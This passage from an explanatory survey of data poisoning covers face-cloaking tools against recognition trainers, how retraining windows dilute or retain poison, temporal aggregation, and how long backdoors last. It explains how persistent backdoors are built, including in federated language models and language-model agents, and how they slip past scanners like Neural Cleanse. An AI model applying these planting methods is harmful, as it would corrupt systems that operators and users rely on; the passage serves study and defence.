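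With the WebFace extractor and no defence, the system misidentified users of the tools 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people who had not altered their photos. The rate was 55% for the original Fawkes (version 0.3) and at least 73% for both Fawkes 1.0 and LowKey.

The first of their two trainers, whom they call adaptive, uses the tools to make altered copies of public photographs of 265 other celebrities, then fine-tunes the extractor on the originals and copies together, all with the correct names. The extractor learns to give both versions of a face similar features, and the trainer then uses it on everybody. The error rate for users of all three tools fell to that of the average person, which ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, puts at 5% to 8%. The same extractor also resisted the tools on a second collection of celebrity pictures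 that it had not trained on.

Adding altered examples with their correct labels works so well here because the poison doesn't change. This trainer runs the attacker's own program without knowing how it works, whereas a defender who simulates poisons has to guess the attacker's method. However, the extractor's training data included examples from all three tools, so the result doesn't show that it would resist a fourth tool.

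The trainer might get this protection by accident, because some people forget to alter a few of their photographs or have friends who post unaltered ones. An extractor trained on both kinds also learns to match altered photographs with unaltered ones.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on altered and unaltered photographs of 25 people. In photographs of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the altered ones, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered. Someone training a recognition model could use it to discard the altered photographs of anyone who also has unaltered ones online. A detector trained only on photographs altered with Fawkes found 99.8% of those altered with LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey found 43.9% of those altered with Fawkes.

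### A trainer who waits

The second trainer, whom they call oblivious, does not know about the tools. This trainer keeps the collected photographs, including the poisoned ones, and later switches to a newer extractor. On the line with Alice and Bob, the new extractor might place Alice's altered photographs at 1 instead of 10. Her real face, at 0, is then closer to her own entry than to Bob's.

The code page for the paper, *FaceCure*, gives separate error rates for one example celebrity, using version 1.0 of Fawkes.

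| Trainer's extractor | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Original extractor, no defence | 97% | 94% |
| Fine-tuned on altered photographs | 3% | 3% |
| MagFace (March 2021) | 0% | 100% |
| CLIP (January 2021), fine-tuned on faces | not given | 24% |

The averages over 20 celebrities followed the same pattern. Fawkes 1.0 worked every time against the extractor it targeted and transferred to several older ones, but failed against MagFace and CLIP. LowKey worked against every extractor built for faces, including MagFace, and failed only against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

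LowKey still gave its users some protection against the researchers' version of CLIP, which misidentified them 16% of the time, about twice its ordinary error rate of 8%. To build this version, the researchers first fine-tuned CLIP on faces, which gave more than 95% accuracy but removed most of its resistance to the poison. They recovered much of that resistance by averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, which lowered accuracy to 92%. A trainer who knew nothing about LowKey would have had little reason to accept the lower accuracy.

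The release dates also make the results harder to interpret. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes is older than both models, but it failed against every extractor it hadn't targeted, including ones that already existed. The face experiments therefore show that the poison transfers badly to unfamiliar models, but they don't quite show that it becomes less effective over time.

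A separate experiment on ordinary photographs is better evidence about the effect of time, although it concerns adversarial examples and not poison. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed adversarial examples against four ImageNet models from around 2015 and tested them on later models. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of them correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. The improvement was uneven, and one model from 2019 classified only 26% correctly, less than some from 2018.

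Neither trainer has to accept lower accuracy for everyone else. The system can run MagFace first and use the more resistant model only when MagFace finds no close match, which happens with fewer than 2% of unaltered pictures. This combination was at least as accurate overall as MagFace alone.

### Why moving last is an advantage

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, the user posts new altered photographs and the trainer adds them to everything collected before. Both can change their methods between rounds, but only the trainer can apply a new method to the old photographs. If the trainer finds a method in round 10 that defeats the poison from round 3, it can train on only the photographs up to round 3, so the user's improvements in rounds 4 to 10 make no difference.

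A user's old photographs stay protected only if their alterations work against every model trained later. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a model resistant to a particular tool appears. The chance that a photograph altered with that tool still protects its owner after ten years is then 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Switching to a better tool doesn't help with the photographs already online. Version 1.0 of Fawkes completely defeats one extractor, but that extractor misidentified a user only 6% of the time when half of the user's pictures had been altered with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The system needs only one good match, and it found one among the pictures altered with the original version. A single unaltered photograph also greatly reduced protection. Most people had unaltered pictures online before these tools existed, so the trainer could rely on those alone.

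Shan and colleagues criticised wearable disguises, such as specially printed glasses, because any tracker that updates its model can easily defeat them. But someone wearing a disguise can change it after the update. Whoever acts last has the advantage, and once a photograph has been published, the trainer acts last.

### When the trainer loses this advantage

Extra time helps the trainer only if the old photographs remain good enough to train on. Faces change slowly, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A spam filter trained only on ten-year-old messages, however, would miss most current spam, so its operator has to accept new data. The poisoner can then study the latest model and send data designed for it. Attackers who return at every retraining are therefore much harder to deal with than a user whose photographs the trainer already has.

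Waiting for a better model also works only if the delay does little harm. A face recognition company loses little if it can't identify one person for a year, but a hospital with a poisoned diagnostic model could harm patients in that time. An attacker who needs only one misclassification may get it long before the better model arrives.

Both trainers need the correct name for each photograph. The adaptive trainer also needs access to the tool, which is easy to get when the tool is meant for the public. LowKey's website, for example, processes a picture in about 30 seconds. A tool that added secret random choices for each user might stop the adaptive trainer from producing similar examples, but it still wouldn't stop a trainer who waits. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem.

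If the trainer rebuilt the gallery every night with the same extractor and the same altered photographs, Alice's entries would stay at 10. The protection fails when the trainer changes the method or obtains better pictures.

### The toolmakers' replies

*LowKey* (2021) partly anticipated the adaptive trainer, warning that specially built robust systems might get around its tool and that the tool doesn't protect users every time. When Fawkes appeared, Ben Zhao, one of its makers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected countermeasures in the short term but thought such tools would play a significant role in the long run. The timing argument instead suggests that protection is most likely to work at first and then fail.

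The Fawkes team later conceded much of this. *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition by Wenger, Shan and colleagues, found that none gives strong protection against recognition systems that keep improving. They accept that a trainer who has a protected photograph can try to break the protection any number of times and needs to succeed only once. They still think corrupting the gallery is promising if users can consistently corrupt all their images, which current tools can't do. Their other suggestions include changes that come with a mathematical guarantee and stronger measures by online platforms to stop companies copying photographs in bulk. Stopping the copying would avoid the timing problem, because the trainer would have no photographs to keep.

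Not everyone accepts that the contest is over. ICLR Blogposts reports that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to treat its conclusion as final, and argues for technical protection as a stopgap while legislation catches up. That is a reasonable position for someone who needs to avoid recognition for six months, but not for someone who needs it for life. (The tools also raise an ethical problem, since they can protect criminals as well as private citizens and may cause the system to name an innocent person.)

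### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed that a trainer may not even need a new model. Their tracker starts with one altered photograph of the user in the gallery and searches a collection that includes unaltered pictures of them. It adds every picture it recognises as the user to the gallery and searches again until it finds no more.

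Against LowKey, the first search found 9.37% of the user's pictures, and the repeated searches found 98.69%. Against Fawkes, the share rose from about 39% to 98.87%. A few chance matches added the user's real features to the gallery, and the rest of the pictures then matched those. Some real systems already work this way. Wenger and colleagues mention that US border authorities add pictures taken at entry points to a larger government database as reference images.

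These figures come from a preliminary test on a single person. Fawkes also did better in the first search than expected from the earlier MagFace results, perhaps because the gallery held only one photograph of the user instead of dozens.

Fan and colleagues also tested tools that alter posted pictures to stop a system from matching them to a genuine photograph of the user. These tools use evasion rather than poisoning. Repeated searches still found at least nine in ten of the altered pictures. The researchers suspect that each tool leaves similar patterns in all of a user's pictures, so one match leads to others. Their own tool, DivTrackee, makes the altered pictures differ from one another, and they report that it raises protection by more than 40%. This makes it harder to use one match to find the next, but each picture still can't change after the user posts it.

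*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Its tool, FaceCloak, computes one mask for each person and applies it to all their photographs. It was effective on ten recognition models in a comparison with 29 other methods. Testing on many models is a sensible check for transfer, but results on ten existing models can't show how well the mask will work on later ones. If Fan and colleagues are right about shared patterns, using the same mask on every picture could also be a weakness.

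Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, instead designed patterns to wear on the face in front of a camera. These greatly reduced the accuracy of every recognition model they tested in simulation, and early trials with people were promising. The wearer can choose a new pattern for a live camera whenever the recognition model changes. But if the operator stores the footage, the wearer can't alter it, just as they can't alter a photograph already posted, and a later model may recognise the face.

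## How long poison survives when a model is retrained on newer data

Unlike face recognition companies, most operators retrain because their old data go out of date, so they add new examples and often discard old ones. Whether this also removes poison depends on how much old data they keep and whether the new model reuses anything from the old one.

### The share of poison in the training window

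Suppose a company collects 10,000 examples and retrains its model from scratch every week. An attacker poisons 100 examples in one week and then stops.

If the company has kept 50 weeks of data, it trains on 500,000 examples, and the 100 poisoned ones make up 0.02%. After another 50 weeks their share falls to 0.01%, but it never reaches zero because they stay in the training set. If the company trains only on the last four weeks, the share is 0.25% for four weeks and then zero. With a one-week window, it is 1% for one week and then zero.

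| Data used at each retraining | Share after a one-week attack | How long the poison stays | Share if the attacker never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 50 weeks so far | 0.02% | Indefinitely | 1% |
| Last four weeks | 0.25% | Four weeks | 1% |
| Last week | 1% | One week | 1% |

Retraining more often, such as every day, wouldn't change these shares.

A shorter window removes the poison sooner but makes it more concentrated until then. For an attacker who needs only one misclassification, a week with 1% of the data poisoned may be better than a year with 0.02%. Geiping and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the data was usually enough for gradient matching to defeat an undefended network.

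The last column assumes that the attacker has been active for as long as the company has been collecting data. If the attacker instead begins after 50 clean weeks and poisons 100 examples a week, the poisoned share of a four-week window reaches the full 1% after four weeks. If the company keeps all its data, the share is only 0.07% by then (400 examples out of 540,000). A longer window therefore gives more protection early in an attack, but it also keeps the poison in the training data for longer after the attack ends.

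### Diluting the poison with clean data

The benefit of a low share of poisoned data depends on the kind of poisoning. Fowl and colleagues tested mixtures of clean and altered images and showed that dilution works well against availability poisoning.

Tao and colleagues used SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, to test the effect of adding clean images to poisoned ones. It has 73,257 training images and another 531,131 that can be used as extra training data. A ResNet-18 with standard training became more accurate as they added more clean images. With adversarial training, the network's accuracy also rose, as did its accuracy on adversarial examples. Tao and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with additional clean data.

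Few companies have seven times as much clean data as poisoned data on hand, but a company that retrains regularly gets a similar effect after an attack ends, because each new week of clean data lowers the poisoned share. Adversarial training would also give it some protection while the new data accumulates.

Diluting poison with clean data is much less reliable against backdoors. Manoj and Blum proved that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't have to grow with the amount of clean data, and experiments on language models have found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents can be enough. If a company keeps all its old data when it retrains, any poisoned examples stay in the training set, however many clean ones it adds.

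### Letting models from different months vote

Defences against poisoning usually assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that this is a poor assumption when an attacker can post as many web pages or open as many accounts as they like. They limit the attack in time instead, using two measures:

> earliness = (last date of data collection) − (date of the first poisoned example) + 1
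>
> duration = (date of the last poisoned example) − (date of the first) + 1

If a company collects data until December and an attacker is active in September and October, the attack has an earliness of 4 months and a duration of 2 months. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples during those two months.

These measures are useful only if the dates are reliable. Wang and Feizi assume that the attacker can't backdate an example but can choose when to submit it. If a website's dates are unreliable, the company can record when it first saw each example.

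Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in each period on the data from the last n periods, and the latest k models vote on every input. With monthly updates, n = 1 and k = 24, each model learns from a single month of data, and the system combines the 24 models from the last two years.

If the attack has an earliness of τ, only the newest τ models can have seen any poison. The others vote as they would have done without the attack. The attack therefore can't change the winning answer y to a rival answer y′ if

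> (untouched votes for y) ≥ (untouched votes for y′) + τ

with one more vote needed if a tie would go to y′. Suppose τ is 8, so that 16 of the 24 models are untouched, and they favour "politics" over "travel" by 13 votes to 3. Even if all eight of the newest models vote for "travel", it gets only 11 votes. If the untouched models had split 11 to 5, the attacker could have won by 13 to 11.

An attack that lasts τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models, because each month of data is used to train n of them. A one-month attack affects one model out of 24 when n = 1, but can affect twelve, or half the votes, when n = 12. A long training window therefore weakens this defence considerably.

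Anyone running the system can count the votes for a particular input and work out how early an attack would have to start, or how long it would have to last, to change the answer. This works even if the data may already contain poison, in which case the count gives the minimum earliness or duration that a past attack would have needed to affect that answer.

### Six years of news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. They simulated monthly updates and tested on the last 35 months, which contain 91,329 headlines, using only models trained on earlier months. Each model was a simple classifier on top of RoBERTa, which stayed fixed.

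They first measured how accurate a single model was with different training windows.

| Category | Last month | Last 6 months | Last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.47% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 36.79% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 55.36% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 59.46% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 51.68% | 57.28% |

Average accuracy hardly changes, but the effect differs greatly between categories. World news changes quickly, so old headlines make the model less accurate. Travel changes slowly and benefits from more examples. A company that shortened its training window to remove poisoned data would do better on world news and worse on college news, and it wouldn't notice either change from average accuracy alone.

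With n = 1 and k = 24, temporal aggregation lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, it guaranteed a correct answer despite any attack that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limit can't be much higher than 11 months, because an attacker who controls 12 of 24 votes can always force at least a tie. The limit for duration is lower because the guarantee has to hold no matter when in the two years the attack happened.

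Wang and Feizi derived their mathematical guarantee without running any attacks, by counting votes on data they assumed to be clean. The guarantee covers an attacker who poisons every example in a month, which would ruin a model trained on that month alone. The method also adds little computation, because the company still trains only one model per month and all the voters can share the same feature extractor. However, the company has to trust that extractor, since a backdoor in RoBERTa could affect all 24 votes.

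The method is also slow to respond to real changes. HuffPost used most of its categories in only some of the months, and a model can't vote for a category that didn't exist when it was trained. A new category would need several months of votes before the system could choose it, so the company couldn't change the system's answers quickly any more than an attacker could.

Temporal aggregation gives the company more time to find the poison, but if the company never finds it, an attacker who keeps adding more will eventually control every vote.

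### Why a backdoor can survive clean training

So far the company has retrained from scratch. If it instead updates the existing model incrementally, a backdoor can remain in its parameters even after the data no longer contains any poisoned examples.

In the classifier used earlier to explain spare capacity, the backdoor is a weight w of 2 on a corner pixel, x₂, that is 0 in every real photograph. When the company trains the classifier further on clean photographs, each one changes w by an amount proportional to x₂. Since x₂ is 0, w stays at 2, and the trigger still works even after a million clean photographs.

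In a real network, the parameters that respond to the trigger usually help process ordinary images too. Training on clean data changes these parameters, which may gradually destroy the backdoor.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that enough training on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. Strong convexity means roughly that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so the clean data determine a single best value for every parameter. The classifier with the corner pixel doesn't meet this condition, because the clean photographs are compatible with any value of w. Neural networks generally don't meet it either, so developers can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular backdoor will disappear.

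Li and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they trained a small network, ResNet-9, on half the training images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then updated it 15 times with new images. To imitate drift, they rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees at each update, or shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs slightly. Without updates, the network's accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

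The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either in the original training set or in the first update, with a patch, a faint overlaid picture or a slight warping of the image. All three backdoors faded over the following updates while natural accuracy stayed about the same. Li and colleagues measured how many updates a backdoor lasted before its success rate fell below 50%, and found several patterns:

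- Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in an update.
- More visible triggers lasted longer than fainter ones.
- Backdoors faded faster when the data drifted more.
- Increasing the poisoned share made a backdoor last longer at first, but beyond a certain point it made it fade sooner.

The theory had predicted that more poison would always take longer to remove, so the last result was a surprise.

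The size of the training steps mattered most. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.01, the backdoors' success rate fell below 50% at the first update, but after 15 updates accuracy had dropped to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it again within each update removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 99% on the digits and 91% on the photographs. Training for four times as long at the usual rate helped much less.

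The backdoor stayed intact if the attacker kept poisoning enough of each update. Once the attacker stopped, the backdoor usually lasted longer if they had poisoned two or five updates rather than one, except with the schedule that used large steps.

Partial fading can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Neural Cleanse, the repair method that reconstructs triggers, also gives each network a suspicion score, and a score above 2 indicates a backdoor. Networks with the patch backdoor averaged 3.13 before any clean update and 1.00 after one, below the clean networks' average of 1.52. The method looks for a trigger that works almost every time, so it can miss one that works only some of the time. A company that plans to scan its model for backdoors should therefore do so before updating it.

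### Small amounts of poison are harder to remove

The attackers in those experiments poisoned a tenth of the data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that fine-tuning becomes much less effective at removing backdoors when the attacker uses less poison. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 clean images, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

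Fine-tuning worked well when the attacker had poisoned 10% or 20% of the data. Retraining only the last layer brought every attack's success rate below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed when the attacker had poisoned 5% or less. The table shows attack success rates with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Trigger | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After feature shift tuning |
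|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 100% | 99.83% | 0.01% |
| Overlaid picture | 98.12% | 82.36% | 0.19% |
| Faint pattern, different for each image | 79.54% | 30.16% | 0.56% |
| Patch, correct labels | 99.16% | 94.83% | 0.30% |

Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the network's internal features. With 10% of the data poisoned, images with the trigger form a cluster well away from ordinary images of the attacker's class, so the last layer can learn to treat them differently. With 1% poisoned, the triggered images lie among the ordinary images of that class, and a last layer that still classifies the ordinary images correctly also assigns the triggered ones to the class.

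Feature shift tuning, their own method, forces the features to change. It replaces the last layer with random weights and then fine-tunes the whole network to minimise

> (loss on the clean images) + α × (w · w_old)

Here w is the new last layer and w_old is the old one, which the poison helped shape. The product w · w_old is large when the two layers point in similar directions, so the penalty pushes them apart, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The method also fixes the length of w, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by making the weights larger in the opposite direction. With a different last layer, the network has to rearrange its features to classify the clean images correctly, which separates the triggered images from the attacker's class.

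Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoned share on CIFAR-10, feature shift tuning reduced the attacks' average success rate from 87.81% to 0.52%, while the model's accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 85.22% to 79.67%. The method still worked with only 50 clean images. One tested attack, which deliberately mixes triggered and clean images in the feature space, succeeded 83.03% of the time before tuning and 1.37% after it. But that attack already existed, and a backdoor designed against feature shift tuning might do better.

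These results help explain why Li and colleagues' experiments were encouraging. They usually poisoned 10% of the data, a share that Min and colleagues also found easy to clean up, and they had far more than 1,000 clean images. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor may therefore do better with less poison, which is also harder to notice. But too little poison can weaken the backdoor. When Min and colleagues halved the poisoned share to 0.5%, the pattern that differs for each image succeeded only 50.20% of the time even before fine-tuning, although both patches still succeeded every time.

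### Backdoors designed to last

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, studied how long backdoors last in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a server. An attacker controls a few devices for a limited time. After the attacker leaves, each honest update may overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor, so the backdoor's chance of surviving falls with every round.

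A small number of parameters account for most of the change in an honest update. Neurotoxin avoids those and puts the backdoor in parameters that honest devices rarely change. These are like the weight w in the corner-pixel classifier, which clean photographs never affect.

In a test on predicting the next word of Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds of clean training, and the backdoor stopped working after 24. With Neurotoxin, the success rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds, and the backdoor still worked occasionally after 170. The attacker contributed only about 0.2% of the updates, but could choose the parameter changes directly, which gave them more power than someone who only poisons data.

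*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) reports a similar contrast in models that learn one task after another. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and planted three ordinary backdoors during the first task. All three stopped working after two or three more tasks. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that backdoors fade faster when the data change more, since new classes change a network more than gradual drift does.

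Guo and colleagues then looked for stable parts of the network. The weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first task changed by 0.05 on average over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. Backdoors placed in stable parts of the network kept high success rates under six continual-learning methods. These methods try to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, some by penalising changes to important parameters, and they can also protect the backdoor. These attacks also required more than access to the data, since the attacker either altered the training code or controlled the training for one task.

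More recent work has found persistent backdoors in much larger models. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger redirected the robot in 86.4% of trials. That rate fell to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, and to 73.4% after 5,000. But the robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop may be due to the model becoming worse at controlling the robot.

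A small share of poisoned data doesn't always explain why a backdoor persists. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a backdoor in language-model agents still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean samples, even though the attacker had poisoned 25% or 50% of the original data. Nobody seems to have tested large and small models under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much model size affects persistence.

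### When the old model labels the new data

A company that discards both the old data and the old parameters can still pass on a backdoor if it uses the old model to label the new data. Developers do this in knowledge distillation, where they train a new model to reproduce an old one's answers, usually to get a smaller or faster model.

Distillation on clean images removes most backdoors. The trigger never appears in those images, so the new model is never trained on the old one's response to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on ImageNet with four ordinary triggers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, but they also designed two that survive distillation.

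| Trigger | Attack success, old model | Attack success, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Overlaid picture | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| Reflection | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| Warping | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Natural pattern in one corner | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| Natural pattern in the coarse structure of the image | 100% | 96.65% |

For the last two triggers, the attacker chose a pattern that many ordinary photographs already contain, and gave false labels to the 3% to 5% of training images that had it, without altering the images themselves. The pattern also appears in the clean photographs used for distillation, and the old model gives the attacker's answer for those that contain it. The new model learns the trigger from these answers, even though nobody has tampered with its training images.

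The attacker in this experiment controlled all of the old model's training. The backdoor also lowered the old model's natural accuracy by two to four points, which a careful developer might notice. When Lee and colleagues left the attacker's class out of the distillation images, the success rate fell to zero. However, a developer who needs the model to recognise that class can't leave it out.

The same problem could affect a company that retrains from scratch on a short window of recent data. If last month's model labels this month's examples, it can pass on what it learned from the poison long after the poisoned examples have left the window. To prevent this, the company needs labels from a source that the attacker hasn't influenced, such as people who check the new examples themselves.

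## Spam filters and intrusion detectors retrained on a schedule

In most experiments on how long the effects of poisoned data last, the attacker stopped after a while. Spammers and network intruders attack every day, and the filters and detectors meant to stop them often train on what they send.

Laishram and Phoha write that "retraining the system opens up an attack surface" because the new training data come from the same environment as the attacks. While the data wait in a buffer for the next retraining, anyone who can send the system an email or a network packet can add to them. If a model is never retrained, attackers have no such opportunity after its release.

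A regular schedule also lets attackers see the result of each update and try again. If each weekly attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Daily retraining would allow 365 attempts, although the attacker would have less time to add poison before each update.

### Spam that teaches a filter to block good mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, such as every week, on all the mail its users receive.

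SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in good mail:

> score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h(w) is the share of good messages that do. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as good, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as "unsure".

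An attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. Users correctly mark it as spam, so the attack is clean-label poisoning. After the next retraining, the filter associates the ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a client's name appears in 20 of the good ones and one of the spam ones. Its score is 0.05, which strongly suggests good mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain the name, the score rises to 0.83. A common word that appears in 1,000 good messages and 50 spam ones also starts at 0.05, but the same attack raises it only to 0.13. The attack therefore does most of its damage through rarer words, such as names and technical terms, which are often the best evidence that a message is genuine. (These figures leave out the adjustment for rare words.)

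Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of emails that included mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total. Each attack message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet discussions. The filter then misclassified 36% of good mail, and they concluded that most users would be better off without it.

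However, when the attack made up 1% of the messages, it contained far more than 1% of the words. At 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could get around such limits, but they didn't test this.

An attacker can also try to block one particular message, as a contractor might to stop a customer receiving a rival's bid. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid, including the names of the rival's staff and products, and sends spam that contains them. In a test with 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 target messages.

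*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) shows four real emails that resemble poisoning attacks on spam filters. They advertise nothing, and three of them contain many rare words. Nobody knows whether their senders meant to poison filters.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It tests every new message before the filter trains on it:

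1. Choose 20 messages at random for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets right.
4. Repeat this with five random selections, and reject the new message if it does too much harm on average.

The defence was tested on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 examples of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack message reduced the number of good test messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

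The separation was less clean in later tests. Nelson ran the defence on training sets of about 1,000 messages with no attack under way, and it discarded 2.8% of the good mail and 3.1% of the spam. This loss of training data is small compared with the harm from an attack that ruins the filter, but it would recur at every retraining.

The defence also failed against attacks aimed at a single message, which may not affect the 50 test messages at all. In Nelson's later tests, it protected some of the targeted messages, but most of the attacks still worked. The defence takes its test messages from the existing training pool, so it depends on that pool being mostly clean.

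Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the score thresholds at each retraining. They reasoned that the attack raises the scores of good mail and spam together, so new thresholds might still separate them. The filter no longer classified any good mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the messages were poisoned.

### Moving the limit a little at a time

The dictionary attack needs only one retraining. Many intrusion detectors are harder to poison all at once because they train only on data that raised no alarm. An attacker can instead send data just inside the current limit, wait for the detector to retrain, and then send slightly more extreme data.

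Suppose a company's detector raises an alarm when a computer uploads more than a set limit in a day. Each week, the company resets it to 10% above the average of the previous week's accepted data. Honest uploads average 100 MB, so the limit starts at 110 MB.

If the attacker controls all the data and always uploads exactly the limit, no upload raises an alarm, and the first retraining moves the average to 110 MB and the limit to 121 MB. The limit rises by 10% each week, so after eight retrainings it is 1.1^8 = 2.14 times as high, at 236 MB.

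If the attacker supplies only a fifth of the data, the average after one week is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102 MB, so the limit rises by 2% to 112.2 MB. If honest uploads stay at 100 MB, they hold the average down, and the limit never reaches 113 MB. The limit would keep rising by 2% a week, to 110 × 1.02^8 ≈ 129 MB after eight retrainings, only if honest uploads also grew by 2% a week, and such growth would raise the limit even without an attacker.

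The attacker's share of the data therefore matters more than the number of retrainings in this example. An attacker who controls all the data can move the limit as far as they like, while one who controls a fifth of it can soon move the limit no further.

### How the window changes the attacker's effort

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this kind of attack on a simple detector. The detector represents each event as a point and raises an alarm for any point outside a sphere of radius r centred on c, the average of the training points. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point outside this sphere.

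They assume that the attacker always knows the model but can only add data, not change what is already there. The first assumption is plausible, since someone who can watch the same network traffic can train almost the same model.

The attacker's best move is to add a point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. If the detector has a fixed window of n points and each new point replaces an average one, the centre moves by r/n, where r is the sphere's radius. Moving the centre by D times the radius therefore takes about D × n points, so the effort grows in proportion to the distance.

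If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The centre moves by r/(n + 1), then r/(n + 2), and so on, and the number of points needed is about:

> M = n × (e^D − 1)

According to Kloft and Laskov, Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially in this case. The table gives approximate results for a detector that starts with 1,000 clean points and retrains after each new point.

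| Distance the centre must move | Points needed, all data kept | Points needed, fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | 22 million | 10,000 |

Training on a fixed window of recent data removes old poisoned points, but it makes this attack much easier for someone who keeps sending new ones. Keeping all the data makes the attack much harder, but the detector also becomes slow to adapt to legitimate changes in behaviour. Once it has 50,000 points, another 1,000 that reflect a new way of working move the centre only 2% of the way towards them.

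Nelson's thesis also gives a bound for a detector that keeps all its data and retrains T times during the attack:

> M ≥ n × ((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1)

With 1,000 clean points and a target two radii away, the attacker needs 15,000 points if the detector retrains 4 times, about 8,300 if it retrains 10 times, and about 6,700 if it retrains 52 times. The attack is impossible with one or two retrainings, because every accepted point has to lie inside the current sphere and so each retraining moves the centre by less than one radius. More frequent retraining lets the attacker place later points closer to the target.

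These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the data once the attack begins, which is rare. Kloft and Laskov therefore also studied a fixed window when the attacker controls only a share ν of new data. They proved a strict upper limit on how far such an attacker can move the centre, no matter how long the attack lasts.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose honest points average 0 and the attacker's points lie one radius beyond the current centre, at c + r. The centre stops moving when the average of the new points equals c:

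> ν(c + r) + (1 − ν) × 0 = c, so c = r × ν/(1 − ν)

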